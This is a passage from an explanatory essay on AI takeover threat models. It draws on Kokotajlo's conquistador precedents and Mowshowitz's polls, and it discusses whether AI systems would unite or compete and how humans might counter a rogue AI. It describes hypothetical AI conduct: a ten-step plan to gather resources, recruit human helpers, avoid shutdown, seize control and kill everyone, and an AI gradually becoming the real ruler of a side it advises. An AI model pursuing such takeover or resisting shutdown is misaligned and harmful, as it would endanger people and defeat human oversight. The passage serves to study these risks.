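Fighting between AI systems might also help people by giving them time to react, though a war could be a disaster for those nearby, as human wars often are for animals. Karnofsky doesn't think a balance of power between companies or governments would help if their AI systems preferred each other's goals to those of their owners. But even a small difference between two systems' goals could make them rivals, especially if each wanted to control everything. Karnofsky considers the question open, but thinks systems built by similar methods may well have a lot in common.

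### Cortés and his allies

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (AI Impacts, 2020) disputes the claim that one small group can't defeat a whole society. It describes three Europeans who quickly overcame much larger powers.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and conquered the Aztec empire, which had several million people, in a little over two years. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor in an ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand European soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal from 1506 to 1513. Some of his enemies had more cannons than he did.

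Kokotajlo concludes that a small force can sometimes take over a large region with technology and strategy that are better, but not overwhelmingly better, even if it knows little about the region beforehand and is divided. Cortés, for example, had to defeat a Spanish army that had come to arrest him. By analogy, an AI might not need miraculous weapons to take over. It could advise one side in a conflict and gradually become that side's real ruler.

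But Cortés won the final attack on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies, not with 500 men. The allies made up about 99 percent of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so in Lanchester's terms, the two sides may have been about equal in number.

Historians such as Matthew Restall (*Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*) stress that the local peoples were divided by rivalries and looked for allies against each other, especially against the strongest power in the region. The Tlaxcalans, for example, had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs and joined Cortés to do it.

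The surviving accounts may also flatter the Spaniards. Gardiner notes in *The Aztec Empire* that Spanish writers presented the conquest as a just war and belittled the local people. These writers had little reason to give their allies most of the credit.

Another objection is that these conquests depended on disease. Smallpox killed a large part of the population of Mexico during the war. It reached the Inca empire before Pizarro did, killing the emperor and helping to start a civil war over the succession. Europeans did not conquer most of Africa until the late 19th century, although many African states had no better technology than the Aztecs or the Incas. One explanation is that Africans already had immunity to European diseases. Kokotajlo at first accepted that such conquests might require chaos and disruption, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. Disease played no part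 in Afonso's victories, though he was only trying to hold ports.

Kokotajlo takes the role of local allies as part of the lesson, so it doesn't refute him. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror can start small, because each victory brings new allies for the next battle.

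The conquest of Mexico is a warning about division for people resisting an AI. The Aztecs' enemies could have driven out the Spaniards at almost any time before 1521, but most considered the Aztecs the greater threat. The Spaniards later broke their treaties and ruled their allies too, although the Tlaxcalans kept some privileges. Similarly, a government might accept help from a dangerous AI because it feared a rival country more. But the AI would need to offer something people wanted, and they could refuse the offer if they understood the bargain in time.

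### What people disagree about

Zvi Mowshowitz tried to find out where these disagreements begin with a series of Twitter polls in 2023. Respondents had to imagine a superintelligence that was already loose on the internet, faster and cleverer than people, able to copy itself and determined to kill everyone. To make the contest fairer, Mowshowitz ruled out self-improvement and fundamentally new technology. The AI had to follow a simple plan of ten steps:

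1. Get money and other resources.
2. Get people to do what it wants, by paying them or in other ways.
3. Use them to accomplish things in the world.
4. Stop any other superintelligence from existing.
5. Gather more power.
6. Repeat these steps as needed.
7. Avoid a shutdown when people notice.
8. Have its human helpers take control.
9. Automate the infrastructure it needs.
10. Kill everyone.

For the plan as a whole, 34.1 percent of respondents thought the AI would probably succeed and 49.1 percent thought it probably wouldn't. The rest only wanted to see the results. The respondents followed AI discussions on Twitter and chose to answer, so the percentages don't measure what the general public thinks.

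Few people doubted that the AI could make money or hire people. The most common objection was to the fourth step, stopping other superintelligences from existing. Only 43.7 percent thought the AI could probably do this, and 48.6 percent thought it couldn't. Mowshowitz agrees that this step is the hardest and most important, because if the AI failed at it, people would have powerful AI on their side too and the fight would be fair. This is the same disagreement as the one over whether AI systems would unite or compete.

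A second group rejected nearly everything from the sixth step on. About a third doubted that the AI could get rid of people even after it controlled the world and all its important infrastructure. Mowshowitz suspects that they never really accepted the premise of an AI much more capable than people. They may have thought, as Grace does, that cleverness is a poor predictor of power. But that is a better reason to doubt the early steps than the last one, when the AI already has power.

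The seventh step depends most on public opposition. Mowshowitz expects people to argue about whether to shut the AI down, while companies that profit from it defend it and the AI itself influences the debate. He also asks what people would physically do, even if they agreed to shut it down, once the AI was running on computers all over the world.

The known options for countering a rogue AI are drastic. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three and found none likely to be reliable: exploding nuclear warheads in space to damage electronics, shutting down the global internet, and releasing another AI to hunt the first.
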